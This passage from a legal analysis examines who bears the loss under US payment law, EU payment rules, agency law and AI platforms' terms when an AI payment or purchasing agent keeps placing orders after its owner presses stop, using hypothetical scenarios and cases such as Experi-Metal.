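Duggan also did not decide separately on the transfers that followed the warning. He had discussed them separately in 2010, when he noted that a bank must have a reasonable opportunity to act on a customer's instruction. Comerica said then that it had stopped the wires as quickly as it could but gave no evidence, so Duggan sent the question to trial. In its trial brief, Comerica Bank (2011) argued that the court should consider each payment order individually. In his trial opinion, Duggan instead considered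 the bank's conduct over the whole day, and Comerica had to bear the entire loss.

If Duggan had judged the orders one by one and found that Comerica dealt fairly until its hold was in place, Comerica would have borne only $49,300 of the loss and Experi-Metal the other $512,099. *Experi-Metal* is therefore good authority that a bank can lose if it cannot justify a slow response, but much weaker authority that a bank must pay for whatever happens in a session it forgot to close.

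### When a payment order binds a business

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, applies it to orders made by AI agents. Most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts come under federal law instead.

The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Commercial Code* (1962) contains the version at issue in *Experi-Metal*. Under section 4A-202, an order to pay can bind the customer in either of two ways:

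- **Authorized order:** the customer authorized it, or agency law makes the customer answerable for it.
- **Verified order:** the bank checked it by a security procedure that the two had agreed on, such as a code or a call-back. The procedure must be commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and complied with the procedure and with any limits the customer had placed on accepting orders.

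A verified order binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The official comments, which the South Carolina General Assembly prints with its own version of the law, explain that a bank often acts on a message on a screen and can't tell who caused it to be sent, so it relies on a test of the message instead of anyone's authority. If the order passes and the other conditions are met, there is no need to consider agency law.

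A working login therefore counts for far more against a bank's customer than it did in the computer-crime cases. Toyota's contractor could not use his live account to prove that he still had permission, whereas a bank doesn't need to prove permission, because the customer agreed beforehand to a procedure for checking orders. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) treats whether the user has legally authorized an agent's payment as a threshold question. But the answer may not affect who pays for a business wire that passes a reasonable security check.

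The procedure only has to be reasonable for that customer and that bank, not the best available. The law treats it as reasonable if the customer turned down a safer procedure that met the same standard and agreed in writing to be bound by orders that passed the weaker one. Since June 2026, New York's amended text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has required this agreement to be "in a record", which includes electronic documents.

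This rule could easily apply to a company with an AI agent. A common safeguard is to have a second person approve each wire, but a company that wants its agent to pay bills overnight has reason to refuse. Experi-Metal had also gone without a second approver. The rule didn't decide its case because Duggan regarded the approver as an optional part of the bank's procedure rather than a separate procedure that the company had refused. Another court might treat it as a separate procedure, particularly if the bank had offered it clearly.

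### Why the owner probably can't use the escape route

Section 4A-203 lets a customer recover the money from some verified orders that it didn't authorize. The customer has to prove that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by either of these:

1. A person whom the customer had at any time entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure.
2. A person who gained access to the customer's equipment for sending orders, or who obtained the information needed to get past the security procedure from a source the customer controlled.

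It doesn't matter whether the customer was careless. Experi-Metal couldn't use this route because the thieves got the codes from its own controller, even though they tricked him.

Suppose the bicycle maker also has an AI agent that pays bills by wire, using a login the owner gave it to the company's bank account. If the agent keeps paying after she presses stop, the words "at any time" are a serious obstacle, because the agent had its duties before she withdrew them. The official comments, in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), describe the rule as covering information obtained from an "agent or former agent" of the customer. The drafters seem to have had dismissed employees in mind, and a switched-off AI agent is in a similar position.

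The owner's argument would look weak if she objected that no entrusted person sent the order because a program isn't a person. The exclusion also covers orders that an entrusted person caused indirectly, and she, or an employee responsible for payments, set up the agent and gave it the login. She also has the burden of proof.

An intruder who copied the login from the agent would be closer to the outsider whom the section was meant to cover. But if the login was on the company's own computer, the intruder got it from a source the customer controlled, and the owner again can't use the section to recover her money. A theft from the platform's servers is harder to decide. According to the comments, the confidential information must come from a source controlled by either the customer or the bank, and a platform that hosts an agent may be neither. The owner could argue that she had no control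 over the platform's servers. The bank could reply that she chose to put the login there and entrusted the platform with duties concerning payments. The text supports both arguments, so she can't count on getting her money back.

A bank can agree in writing to take on more of the loss than the law requires. Without such an agreement, the owner's best protection against a runaway agent is to tell the bank quickly.

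### What a call to the bank changes

The owner can tell the bank not to accept any more orders from the agent, and she can cancel an order the agent has already sent, but the two have different requirements.

Suppose she presses stop at noon, but the agent's session at the bank stays open. The agent's orders pass an agreed and reasonable security procedure, and the bank normally sends wires within seconds.

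| Time | Event | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | The agent wires $20,000 | Bicycle maker |
| 12:15 | The owner phones the bank and tells it to accept nothing more from the agent | |
| 12:17 | The agent wires $15,000 | Bicycle maker, unless the bank could have acted within two minutes |
| 12:50 | The agent wires $10,000 | Bank |

The bank had no reason to doubt the 12:10 order, and by 12:15 it was too late to cancel it. A bank accepts an order to pay someone at another bank when it sends its own order onward. After that, under section 4A-211, a cancellation works only if the bank agrees or the rules of the payment system allow it, and the order the bank sent onward must be cancelled too. Unless the customer and the bank have agreed otherwise, the customer owes the bank its expenses for the attempt, including reasonable legal fees, even if the attempt fails.

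Who pays for the later orders depends on whether the owner's instruction arrived in time to give the bank "a reasonable opportunity to act on it" before the bank accepted those orders. The law doesn't specify a number of minutes. Two minutes would be enough for a bank whose staff can freeze an account while the customer is on the phone, but not for one whose staff have to call another department. At Comerica, the news passed through at least four employees before the session ended. Duggan never said whether the 19 or 25 minutes it took to flag the accounts was fast enough.

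The 12:50 order comes 35 minutes after the call, and a bank would need a good explanation for accepting it. Comerica would have had even more trouble explaining its $49,300 wire, which the thieves entered 41 minutes after the hold had final approval. It said that an employee had made an honest mistake, not that it had lacked time to stop this wire. That bears on good faith, but the bank must also prove that it complied with the customer's instruction, and an honest mistake is still a failure to comply.

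Comerica also argued that only written instructions counted, because the section refers to "any written agreement or instruction of the customer". Allison had given hers by telephone. In 2010 Duggan considered her instruction under the reasonable-opportunity rule without objecting that it was oral, but at trial he didn't rule on whether oral instructions count. It is therefore sensible for an owner to phone first, because that is faster, and to send the same instruction in writing straight afterwards.

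If the bank can't hold the customer to an order, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the payment with interest. The bank can't remove this duty in its standard terms. The customer should report the unauthorized order within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after hearing of it from the bank. A customer who reports late loses only the interest.

A phone call may not be enough to cancel an order that is still waiting. Suppose the agent had also entered a $6,000 wire at 11:58, to go out at 16:00. The owner's call at 12:15 comes well before then, but if the bank and the customer have a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it too unless the bank agrees to waive it. If the only security device is connected to the agent, the owner may be unable to prove that the cancellation comes from her company. A bank that disables every login in response to the emergency, as Comerica did,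 could also leave her unable to prove it.

The bank may also set a daily cut-off time for cancellations and treat any that arrive later as received the next business day. The cut-off rule mentions payment orders and their cancellation or amendment, but not a general instruction to accept no more orders. The owner would therefore do well to ask the bank, in the same call, to cancel the waiting wire and to refuse anything further from the agent.

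Even when a bank should have refused an order, it doesn't always have to refund the money. The comments describe a 1986 case in which someone without authority wired money from a joint venture's account to pay a debt the venture owed. The court refused to make the bank return the money, because the venture had lost nothing. If the $10,000 the agent sent at 12:50 paid a genuine bill, a court could deny the bicycle maker a refund for the same reason. This outcome is likely when an agent was only slightly out of control, though it is unlikely with a thief.

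### A bank that should have noticed

An owner who didn't call in time might still argue that the bank should have spotted the problem itself. Duggan's remarks about the overdraft and the foreign payees give this argument some support, but *Hegira Health v. Fifth Third Bank*, decided by the same district court on 30 July 2026, shows how easily it can fail.

ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a person posing as a Fifth Third fraud officer obtained Hegira's login and administrative access to its accounts. Somebody then changed the settings so that wires needed approval from one person instead of two. Fifth Third processed 14 wires, worth about $2.09 million, to payees at the same Miami address. Hegira recovered some of the money and sued for the rest, arguing that the bank's risk scoring, alerts and holds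 should have stopped the transfers.

Judge Susan DeClercq dismissed the case without a trial. Under Article 4A, a security procedure is something the bank and the customer have agreed on, and Hegira hadn't alleged that they had agreed on any of these measures. The official comments support her, saying that the term doesn't cover checks a bank decides to carry out by itself. A bank that runs a fraud detector for its own purposes therefore hasn't promised its customers that the detector will work.

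Her reasoning, as the ABA Banking Journal reports it, is less convincing as an answer to the whole claim. If the parties had not agreed on any procedure, the wires could not be verified orders, and agency law would decide who paid. According to the comments, a bank that fails to offer a reasonable procedure "acts at its peril" when it accepts a doubtful order. Hegira seems to have built its case on the bank's monitoring, but it might have done better to make the bank prove which procedure it had followed.

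Other customers have had mixed results. The Texas Bankers Association's *No Duty for Banks to Investigate Fraudulent Transactions* describes a case in which a Florida federal court dismissed a claim that Truist Bank was negligent in, among other things, failing to send an alert when someone changed the account information. But in *Grainmarket LLC v. PNC Bank National Association et al* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, a customer alleged that the bank had let a hacker change its administrator's credentials without double verification. The judge thought this specific enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether the bank was liable.

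A runaway AI agent would usually be harder to notice than the thieves in these cases. It uses its ordinary login, pays suppliers the company has paid before and may send dozens of wires on a normal day, so even a bank with good monitoring might have no reason to stop it. The bicycle maker's claim would be much stronger if it had told the bank beforehand to refuse any wire above $5,000 or to a payee not on a list. The comments give both as examples of limits a bank must respect, so the company would only have to show the limit and the wire that broke it.

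## Does an agent's stop button protect a consumer's card or bank account?

A company has to negotiate limits like these with its bank, while a consumer has some protections that a bank can't remove by contract. The most useful ones begin only when she notifies the bank, but pressing stop normally notifies only the AI platform.

Suppose a shopper lets an AI agent buy household goods with the debit card for her personal bank account.

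| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | She presses stop at the AI platform |
| 12:05 | The agent spends $300 |
| 12:20 | She phones her bank and says the agent may no longer use the card |
| 12:22 | The agent spends $200 |

In the United States, she will probably have to pay for the $300 purchase but not the $200 one. Her phone call explains the difference, since the stop command came before both purchases.

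### When a debit payment is unauthorized

Regulation E is the US federal rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers from personal accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes it with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

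The shopper could say that she ended the agent's actual authority at noon. But the definition has an exception for anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which means a card, code or other means of access to the account. Payments by that person don't count as unauthorized until the consumer notifies the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official comment, if a family member or co-worker, for example, goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" for those payments unless she has notified the bank.

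The exception makes sense from the bank's side. The bank sees a valid card and cannot know what the consumer has told her nephew or her software. She chose whom to trust with the card, and she can end the risk by calling the bank.

The condition about benefit also matters after the call. If the shopper keeps and uses the $200 of goods, she has benefited from the purchase and can hardly call it unauthorized, so she should refuse the parcel or send it back.

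### Has she furnished anything?

Goodwin has little doubt that a user who gives an agent her login or card details is responsible for the payments it makes, whether the agent is a person or a program, until the bank hears that she has withdrawn permission. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes, sees a gap in the law because Regulation E doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds.

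The gap is small when the shopper types her card number or bank login into the platform's website. Regulation E defines a "person" to include organizations, so she has furnished her card to the company that runs the agent, and it doesn't matter that the agent is a program.

Her argument is stronger if she never handed over the card. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes how card networks are replacing card details with single-purpose tokens for AI agents, with spending and usage controls that the consumer can set. If the network creates the token and delivers it to the platform, the shopper may never have held it, so she could argue that she furnished nothing. She could also argue that the token is not an access device, because the definition covers means of access that "may be used by the consumer", and only the agent can use the token.

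The bank would reply that the token exists only because she asked for it, and that having a key cut for someone is much like lending them your own. The bank's reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, although hers fits the wording at least as well.

If the agent runs on the shopper's own laptop and no other company is involved, she may count as the person making the payments. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the browser assistant as a tool through which the user herself accessed the store. If a court applied the same reasoning to payments, the shopper would have initiated both purchases, and neither would be unauthorized. Her call to the bank would not help under this definition, because the notice rule concerns payments by another person. A court would probably resist this result, since it would leave her worse off with a faulty program than with a dishonest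 relative. She could also argue under her account agreement or state law that the bank ignored a clear instruction.

### What the liability limits cover

Regulation E is best known for limiting what consumers can lose to thieves. The limits appear in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations:

- If the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that her access device is lost or stolen, she owes at most $50.
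- If she takes longer, she owes at most $500.
- If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is no limit on her liability for later transfers that the bank proves a timely report would have prevented. This liability ends when she notifies the bank.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example. A thief takes a card on Monday, and the owner learns of the theft that day but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner owes $50 of Tuesday's loss and $450 of Thursday's, which brings her to the $500 limit. If the thief spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150, because her liability for losses in the first two business days is limited to $50.

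Neither carelessness nor a contract with the bank can raise these limits. A consumer who writes her PIN on her card and then loses it owes at most $50 if she reports the loss promptly. But the limits apply only to unauthorized transfers, which don't include transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave her card. A consumer who lets an AI agent use her card may therefore owe everything it spends before she calls the bank, even if she gave it careful instructions.

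What the shopper owes for her agent's purchases therefore depends heavily on how a court classifies its access:

| How a court might see the agent's access | She owes, of the $300 | She owes, of the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| She furnished an access device to the platform | $300 | $0 |
| The token is an access device, but she didn't furnish it | Up to $50 | $0 |
| The token isn't an access device | $0 | $0 |
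| The agent is her own tool, so she made both purchases | $300 | $200, unless other law helps her |

The two middle rows assume that pressing stop ended the agent's actual authority and that she received no benefit. The third row also assumes that she reports the purchases within 60 days of her statement, because the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply to transfers made without an access device. The first row is the most likely outcome for a card number or login that she typed in herself, and it is the safest to plan for in any case.

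### Could the stop command count as notice to the bank?

The shopper's loss in the first row would also fall to zero if the bank had notice before 12:05. Pressing stop might have given the bank that notice in any of three ways.

The platform could have notified the bank for the customer. The CFPB accepts notice from someone acting on the consumer's behalf, such as a person who reports a lost card for someone in hospital, although the bank may ask for documents showing that they are acting for the consumer. That comment concerns reports of loss, theft and unauthorized transfers, but there is no obvious reason to treat the withdrawal of a permission differently. A platform that automatically told the bank at noon could therefore have saved its customer $300.

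The shopper might also argue that pressing the button was enough even if the platform told nobody. Under section 1005.6, a consumer gives notice by taking the steps reasonably necessary to give the bank the information, whether or not any employee receives it. This argument has some force if the button was labelled "cancel this agent's access to my card" and the platform had promised to inform the bank, but very little if the button simply stopped the program.

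Finally, the platform might itself be a financial institution under Regulation E. The term includes any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfer services. An AI company that gave its customers a payment account or a virtual card could meet this definition. The stop command would then have gone to an institution with duties under the regulation, and the company would have difficulty claiming that it hadn't received notice.

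Without one of these, she has to contact the bank. Section 1005.6 allows notice in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts from the moment she posts it. She doesn't need her card number if she can identify the account another way. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can hold her liable for any unauthorized transfer only if it has already given her the phone number and address to use. A clear statement that the agent may make no more payments is more useful than a complaint about one odd charge.

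Once the shopper has given notice, she is better protected than a business. The law on business wires gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on an instruction, so a company might bear the loss on a wire sent two minutes after its call. The exception in Regulation E has no such allowance, so the bank bears the loss if it is slow to act after notice. The shopper notified her bank at 12:20, so the $200 taken at 12:22 is not her loss, even if the bank needed ten minutes to block the card.

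### Credit cards and apparent authority

If the shopper's agent had used a credit card, Regulation Z would apply instead. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use before she notifies the card issuer, and nothing for any afterwards. Companies are protected too, so the bicycle maker would be covered for a company credit card, although Regulation E doesn't cover its bank account. An issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company.

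The definition of unauthorized use is narrower than in Regulation E, because the user must have no actual, implied or apparent authority. State law determines whether such authority exists. The CFPB's comment nevertheless gives nearly the same rule as for debit cards. A cardholder who gives someone her card and permission to use it is liable even if that person exceeds the permission, unless she has notified the creditor that the person may no longer use the card. Under that comment, the shopper again owes the $300 but not the $200.

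The $200 is less certain because apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes. Of the two third parties involved, the card issuer knows by 12:22 that the agent has lost its permission, but the shop doesn't.

In *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983), a woman had told her bank that she would no longer pay for her husband's purchases on her account, but he kept his card and went on using it. The Utah Supreme Court held her liable, reasoning that a card in his own name gave him apparent authority, because it would lead a shop to believe he was allowed to use the account. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), the federal appeals court for New York held a company liable for about $89,000 of charges by a pilot who had used its card for flights it hadn't permitted. By lending him the card, the company had led sellers to believe that he could use it.

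*Walker Bank* is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's comment, which seems the more sensible rule for AI agents. An issuer that knows the agent has been dismissed can refuse its next purchase, but the cardholder can't warn every online shop. The court also relied on a plastic card with the husband's name on it, which the wife could have tried to get back, whereas nobody can ask for the return of a token. But no court appears to have settled the point for AI agents, and Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on them as of November 2026.

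Credit cards have another advantage, which doesn't depend on who knew what at 12:05. Goodwin notes that Regulation Z lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The shopper could refuse the $300 parcel and dispute the charge. After a reasonable investigation, the issuer has to credit a valid claim, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Goodwin also warns merchants that some consumers will dispute charges merely because they dislike what the agent chose.

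Under Regulation Z, a cardholder doesn't owe even the $50 if someone with no authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card, because the issuer had no means of identifying the person who placed the order. This would help the shopper if an intruder copied her card number from the platform, but not if an agent that still had apparent authority placed the order.

### Payment credentials made for agents

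Card networks could make much of this argument unnecessary. Halting the agent's program alone would leave its payment token working, but if the stop button also cancelled the token, and the network or bank refused it from then on, both purchases would fail. The token is separate from the card, so the shopper could still use the card herself.

Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with the network. According to the law firm Goodwin, they must also verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. A platform whose agent keeps buying after a stop command is arguably no longer enforcing those limits. Goodwin also recommends that platforms make a withdrawal of authority take effect "before the next transaction executes", which would have prevented both purchases, but this is only the firm's advice. Visa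 may enforce its own rules by fining the platform without compensating the shopper, and following those rules doesn't protect the platform from customers' claims.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, whose cryptographic signatures tie a purchase to the limits the consumer set. The signatures are meant to defeat attacks that secretly change the agent's shopping instructions. They would also be good evidence that the consumer once agreed to purchases of a certain kind.

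A signed mandate is much weaker evidence that the shopper still agreed at 12:05. Like a self-contained token, it still passes a signature check after she presses stop, so the shop or the payment company could learn of the withdrawal only from a newer record. The mandate might even hurt her in a dispute, since the $300 purchase would come with her signature.

The card networks' promise of zero liability may not cover all of a consumer's losses. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that the major networks voluntarily go beyond federal law and don't hold cardholders liable for unauthorized transactions. That would remove the $50 in the debit-card table but might not remove the $300, because a purchase by someone to whom the consumer furnished her card isn't unauthorized. The association concludes that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. It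 represents large retail banks, which benefit from that reading, but the text of Regulation E supports it.

The association also expects new payment systems, some based on digital currencies, that may not offer the same protections. An agent looking for the lowest price might choose one of them. The shopper could then find that the agent had paid the $300 through a system she never chose and that she had no bank to call.

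When the cardholder doesn't pay for the $200 purchase, another party bears the loss. The card issuer may be able to recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, which is a forced reversal of a card payment. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes how merchant, issuer and agent platform divide losses as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond plain fraud. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and sells tools for detecting agents, so it has a reason to stress the uncertainty. But a purchase after a failed stop does go beyond plain fraud, because it can happen without anyone in the chain acting dishonestly.

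### The European rules

Notice also matters greatly under European law. Under Article 74 of the EU's current payment services directive, known as PSD2, a payer generally bears no loss from the use of a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login after notifying her payment provider, unless she acted fraudulently. Before that, she may have to bear up to €50. *Directive 2007/64/EC* (2007), which PSD2 replaced, already required providers to prevent all use of a payment instrument after notice.

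A new Payment Services Regulation will replace PSD2, but it isn't law yet. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. As of 2 November, the European Parliament still had to vote. The chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. According to PwC Legal, the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so even if that happened in January 2027, PSD2 would govern payments until October 2028.

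Article 53 of the agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in April, keeps the provider's duty to prevent all use after notice. It also requires providers to offer a free way to give notice at all times, with human support at least during business hours, and to help the user prove, for 18 months, that she gave notice. If the shopper lived in France and made the same purchases in euros, her bank would bear the loss from the €200 payment at 12:22, which it should have blocked.

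The €300 payment is less clear, and the European rules may be better for her than the American ones. If she denies having authorized a payment, Article 55 requires the provider to prove that she did. A record that the payment passed every login check is not necessarily enough. The provider must also invite her to explain what happened before deciding against her, and she could produce the platform's record of the stop command at 12:00. The bank would answer that she had given the agent permission and that nobody told it otherwise until 12:20. Both accounts are accurate, so the outcome depends on whether she can withdraw permission without telling the bank.

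If she wins, Article 56 requires the bank to refund her by the end of the next business day. The bank can take up to 15 business days if it has good reason to suspect that she was grossly negligent or dishonest. The bank might have such a reason if she left the agent running for hours after noticing that the stop button had failed, but probably not if she delayed for 20 minutes.

Some agents don't use cards. Freshfields notes that open banking, which lets outside companies connect to bank accounts with the customer's consent, allows agents to start payments directly from an account. In EU law, a company that starts such payments for customers is a payment initiation service provider. Under Article 66, the payer can't revoke a payment order after giving that provider permission to initiate the payment. The rule is simple to apply when the payer approves each payment as it happens. If an agent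 has a general permission to shop, the bank might argue that the payer approved every payment on the day she set up the agent, though the article seems to be written for single payments.

The bank still has to refund the consumer first if the payment was unauthorized. It can then recover the money from the payment initiation provider if that provider is liable. The provider has to prove that the payment was authorized and that no technical fault in its own part of the process affected it. If the AI platform is the provider, it would have to explain a stop button that didn't work.

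## Who bears the loss on ordinary orders: principal, platform or supplier?

No payment statute covers the bicycle maker's orders for parts. The supplier sells on invoice, so no bank or card issuer has moved money it could refund. Who pays depends on agency law, contract law and the terms the owner accepted from her platform.

### Dividing the loss between the bicycle maker and its supplier

The $8,000 order probably binds the bicycle maker. At 12:10 the supplier had heard nothing from the owner, and the order arrived with a valid token. If the bicycle maker had also paid for similar orders from this agent in earlier months, the supplier could reasonably believe that the agent still had authority, as apparent authority requires.

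The bicycle maker may still owe less than $8,000. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller whose customer backs out of an order for unfinished goods must use reasonable commercial judgment in deciding whether to finish them. Nobody else wants these parts, so the supplier should normally stop work. It can then claim its lost profit and what it has already spent, minus what the scrap is worth. Suppose the parts would cost $6,000 to make, which leaves a profit of $2,000. If the supplier has spent $500 by the time the owner cancels and can sell the scrap for $100, its claim is:

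**$2,000 + $500 − $100 = $2,400**

If the supplier has already finished the parts and can't resell them, it can claim the full $8,000. Cancelling quickly can therefore save the owner money even on an order that binds her company. But she told the supplier only that the agent had no further authority, which doesn't cancel earlier orders. She needs to find out what the agent has ordered and cancel each order expressly.

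The same is true of the $6,000 order the agent placed in the supplier's queue at 11:58. The agent still had the owner's permission then, so her stop command can't undo the order. If she cancels it before production starts at 18:00, and the supplier's profit is again a quarter of the price, her company owes about $1,500. If she says nothing, the company will probably owe the full $6,000.

The supplier will probably bear the loss on the $5,000 order. Its staff read at 12:25 that the agent no longer acted for the bicycle maker, and the fact that the agent's token still worked at 12:30 was weak evidence against the owner's own message. The supplier could argue that five minutes was too short to act on the message, because the Code allows for the time a reasonable routine takes to get a message to the people handling the transaction. A well-run supplier might need 15 minutes to block one customer's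 agent.

That argument would help a bank more than a manufacturer. A bank can send a wire in seconds, but the supplier still had to cut metal after its software accepted the order. Whoever read the message could have told the workshop to ignore anything new from this agent. If the supplier stopped the order before work began, it would lose almost nothing. If it made the parts anyway, it would lose the $3,750 they cost to make, and it couldn't claim a profit on an order that didn't bind the customer. But if the bicycle maker kept and used the parts, a court could treat that as approval of the order.

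Small changes to the facts can move the loss from one company to the other.

| Facts | Who bears the $8,000 order | Who bears the $5,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| The bicycle maker has paid for months of similar orders | Bicycle maker | Supplier |
| The supplier could have checked the token's status but had never agreed to | Probably bicycle maker | Supplier |
| The contract required a status check and the supplier skipped it | Probably supplier | Supplier |
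| The supplier checked, got the answer "inactive" and went ahead | Probably supplier | Supplier |
| The two companies had never dealt with each other | Uncertain | Supplier |
| A well-run supplier would have needed 15 minutes to act on the notice | Bicycle maker | Possibly bicycle maker |

If the supplier needed the 15 minutes, the bicycle maker might owe the supplier its profit and early costs on the $5,000 order, but not the cost of work the supplier did after the message should have reached it.

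Apparent authority puts the whole loss on either the bicycle maker or the supplier. A court that thinks the supplier was a little careless at 12:10 can't use the doctrine to split the $8,000. It also can't use the doctrine to make the platform contribute, because the platform isn't a party to the sale. The bicycle maker has to bring a separate claim against the platform over the faulty stop button.

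### What platforms' terms provide

The bicycle maker's platform is imaginary, but the terms of four large AI and cloud companies suggest what its contract would contain. All four companies hold customers responsible for what happens under their accounts.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of "dots", the company's personal agents, decide how much access and authority to give a dot, must supervise it, and are "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". The owner could argue that an order placed after her stop command wasn't made on her behalf. OpenAI could reply that "on your behalf" only identifies whose agent placed the order.

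AWS customers have less room for that argument. They are responsible for all activity under their accounts "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused the activity (AWS, 2026). Google's clause on accounts has no such exception. It covers "any use" of the account and makes the customer responsible for the security of its API keys (Google, 2025).

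Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is likewise responsible for all activity under its account. Courts often read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, but Anthropic's business customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make individual users responsible for all "Actions", meaning things the software does on their behalf based on their inputs, though a user could point out that her last input was an instruction to stop.

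Large customers don't necessarily get a better clause. The version of OpenAI's business agreement for US government buyers (OpenAI, 2026) also makes them responsible for all activities under their accounts.

The next table compares the reporting duties and liability caps. OpenAI's entry comes from the business agreement it published in May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap.

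| Terms | Customer's duty when something goes wrong | Cap on the company's liability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Promptly report unauthorized access | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Anthropic, business | Promptly report a compromised account | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, consumer | Immediately report unauthorized access | Payments in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater |
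| Google, cloud services | Promptly report unauthorized use and try to end it | Fees in the previous 12 months, except for fraud |
| AWS | Suspend any end user who breaks the terms | Payments in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the loss |

None of these clauses on accounts, reporting or liability addresses a credential that still works after the customer revokes it. The closest is AWS's rule that customers pay for any use of its services after their agreement ends. But that rule applies when the whole contract ends, and a customer who deletes one key usually keeps the account.

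Reporting misuse also protects the customer much less than it does under payment law. When a shopper tells her bank that an agent may no longer use her debit card, the bank bears later losses. Customers of these platforms have a duty to report misuse, but under these clauses a report doesn't shift later losses to the platform. The companies also differ on when a report takes effect. Google treats an email as received when the customer sends it, while Anthropic's business terms require written notice and count it only on receipt. An owner who pressed stop without writing to Anthropic might not have given it formal notice.

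### A promise that the stop button works

The owner's simplest claim would be that the platform promised a working stop button and didn't provide one. In its business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation. Under such a warranty, the 12:10 order would be good evidence of a breach if the platform's help page promised that the stop button ends all access immediately, but not if the page warned that existing tokens can last another hour.

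Other platforms' terms give her less basis for a claim. AWS and Anthropic provide their services "as is", and Google disclaims every warranty that its agreement doesn't expressly contain. A separately negotiated contract might still contain a promise she could rely on, but a general expectation that stop buttons work would be a weak basis for a claim.

After proving a breach, the owner would have to show that the contract lets her recover this kind of loss. All four companies exclude indirect or consequential losses in their business terms. Broadly, a direct loss follows naturally from the breach, while a consequential loss depends on the customer's other dealings. The platform would argue that an unwanted contract with a supplier is a consequential loss. The owner could answer that a purchasing agent exists to make contracts with suppliers, so an unwanted contract is the most natural result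 of failing to stop the agent. Her argument seems better, but a court might not accept it.

The cap would then limit what she gets. If the bicycle maker pays its platform $150 a month, a 12-month cap is $1,800. If it owed its supplier the full $8,000, it would still bear $6,200 after winning its case. If it had been on the platform for only three months, the cap would be $450. OpenAI and Anthropic also send business disputes to arbitration, after giving the parties 60 and 45 days respectively to try to settle, and few companies would go through that process for $1,800.

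OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, which roughly means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Issuing a 60-minute token would hardly qualify, since many careful organizations do it. A platform that had known for months that its stop command often failed to reach running agents, and had told nobody, would be much more likely to lose the protection of such a cap.

### A message that the agent has stopped

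The owner might have a better claim if the platform told her something false. Google told customers who deleted an API key, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." Leon, whose tests found keys working for up to 23 minutes after deletion, calls that statement "demonstrably false".

In US law, a business that carelessly gives others false information to guide their decisions may have to pay for losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it. The customer must show that a truthful message would have changed the outcome. Suppose the bicycle maker's platform told the owner at noon that her agent could place no more orders. If it had warned her that orders might continue until 12:40, she would have phoned the supplier at 12:02, and the supplier would have had notice before the $8,000 order arrived. The false message therefore cost her company whatever it owes on that order.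 If she would have sent the same email at the same time anyway, the message caused no loss.

Google's customers would also have to overcome a clause that rules out any remedy for statements outside the agreement, "whether made negligently or innocently". The clause begins "In entering into this Agreement", so a customer could argue that it covers only what Google said before the contract, and not the deletion message, which appears long afterwards. AWS's equivalent clause is worded more narrowly and covers only "prior or contemporaneous" statements.

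Neither that clause nor the cap would protect Google from a claim of fraud. Google's terms leave liability for fraudulent misrepresentation unlimited, and California law, which governs most of these contracts, doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud. As Leon understood it, Google's team regarded the delay as a known property of the system, which would help a customer prove that Google knew about it. But engineers can know about a delay without anyone intending to deceive customers. Google could also argue that "once deleted" refers to the end of the deletion process, not the moment the customer clicks. The wording seems much more likely to be careless than fraudulent.

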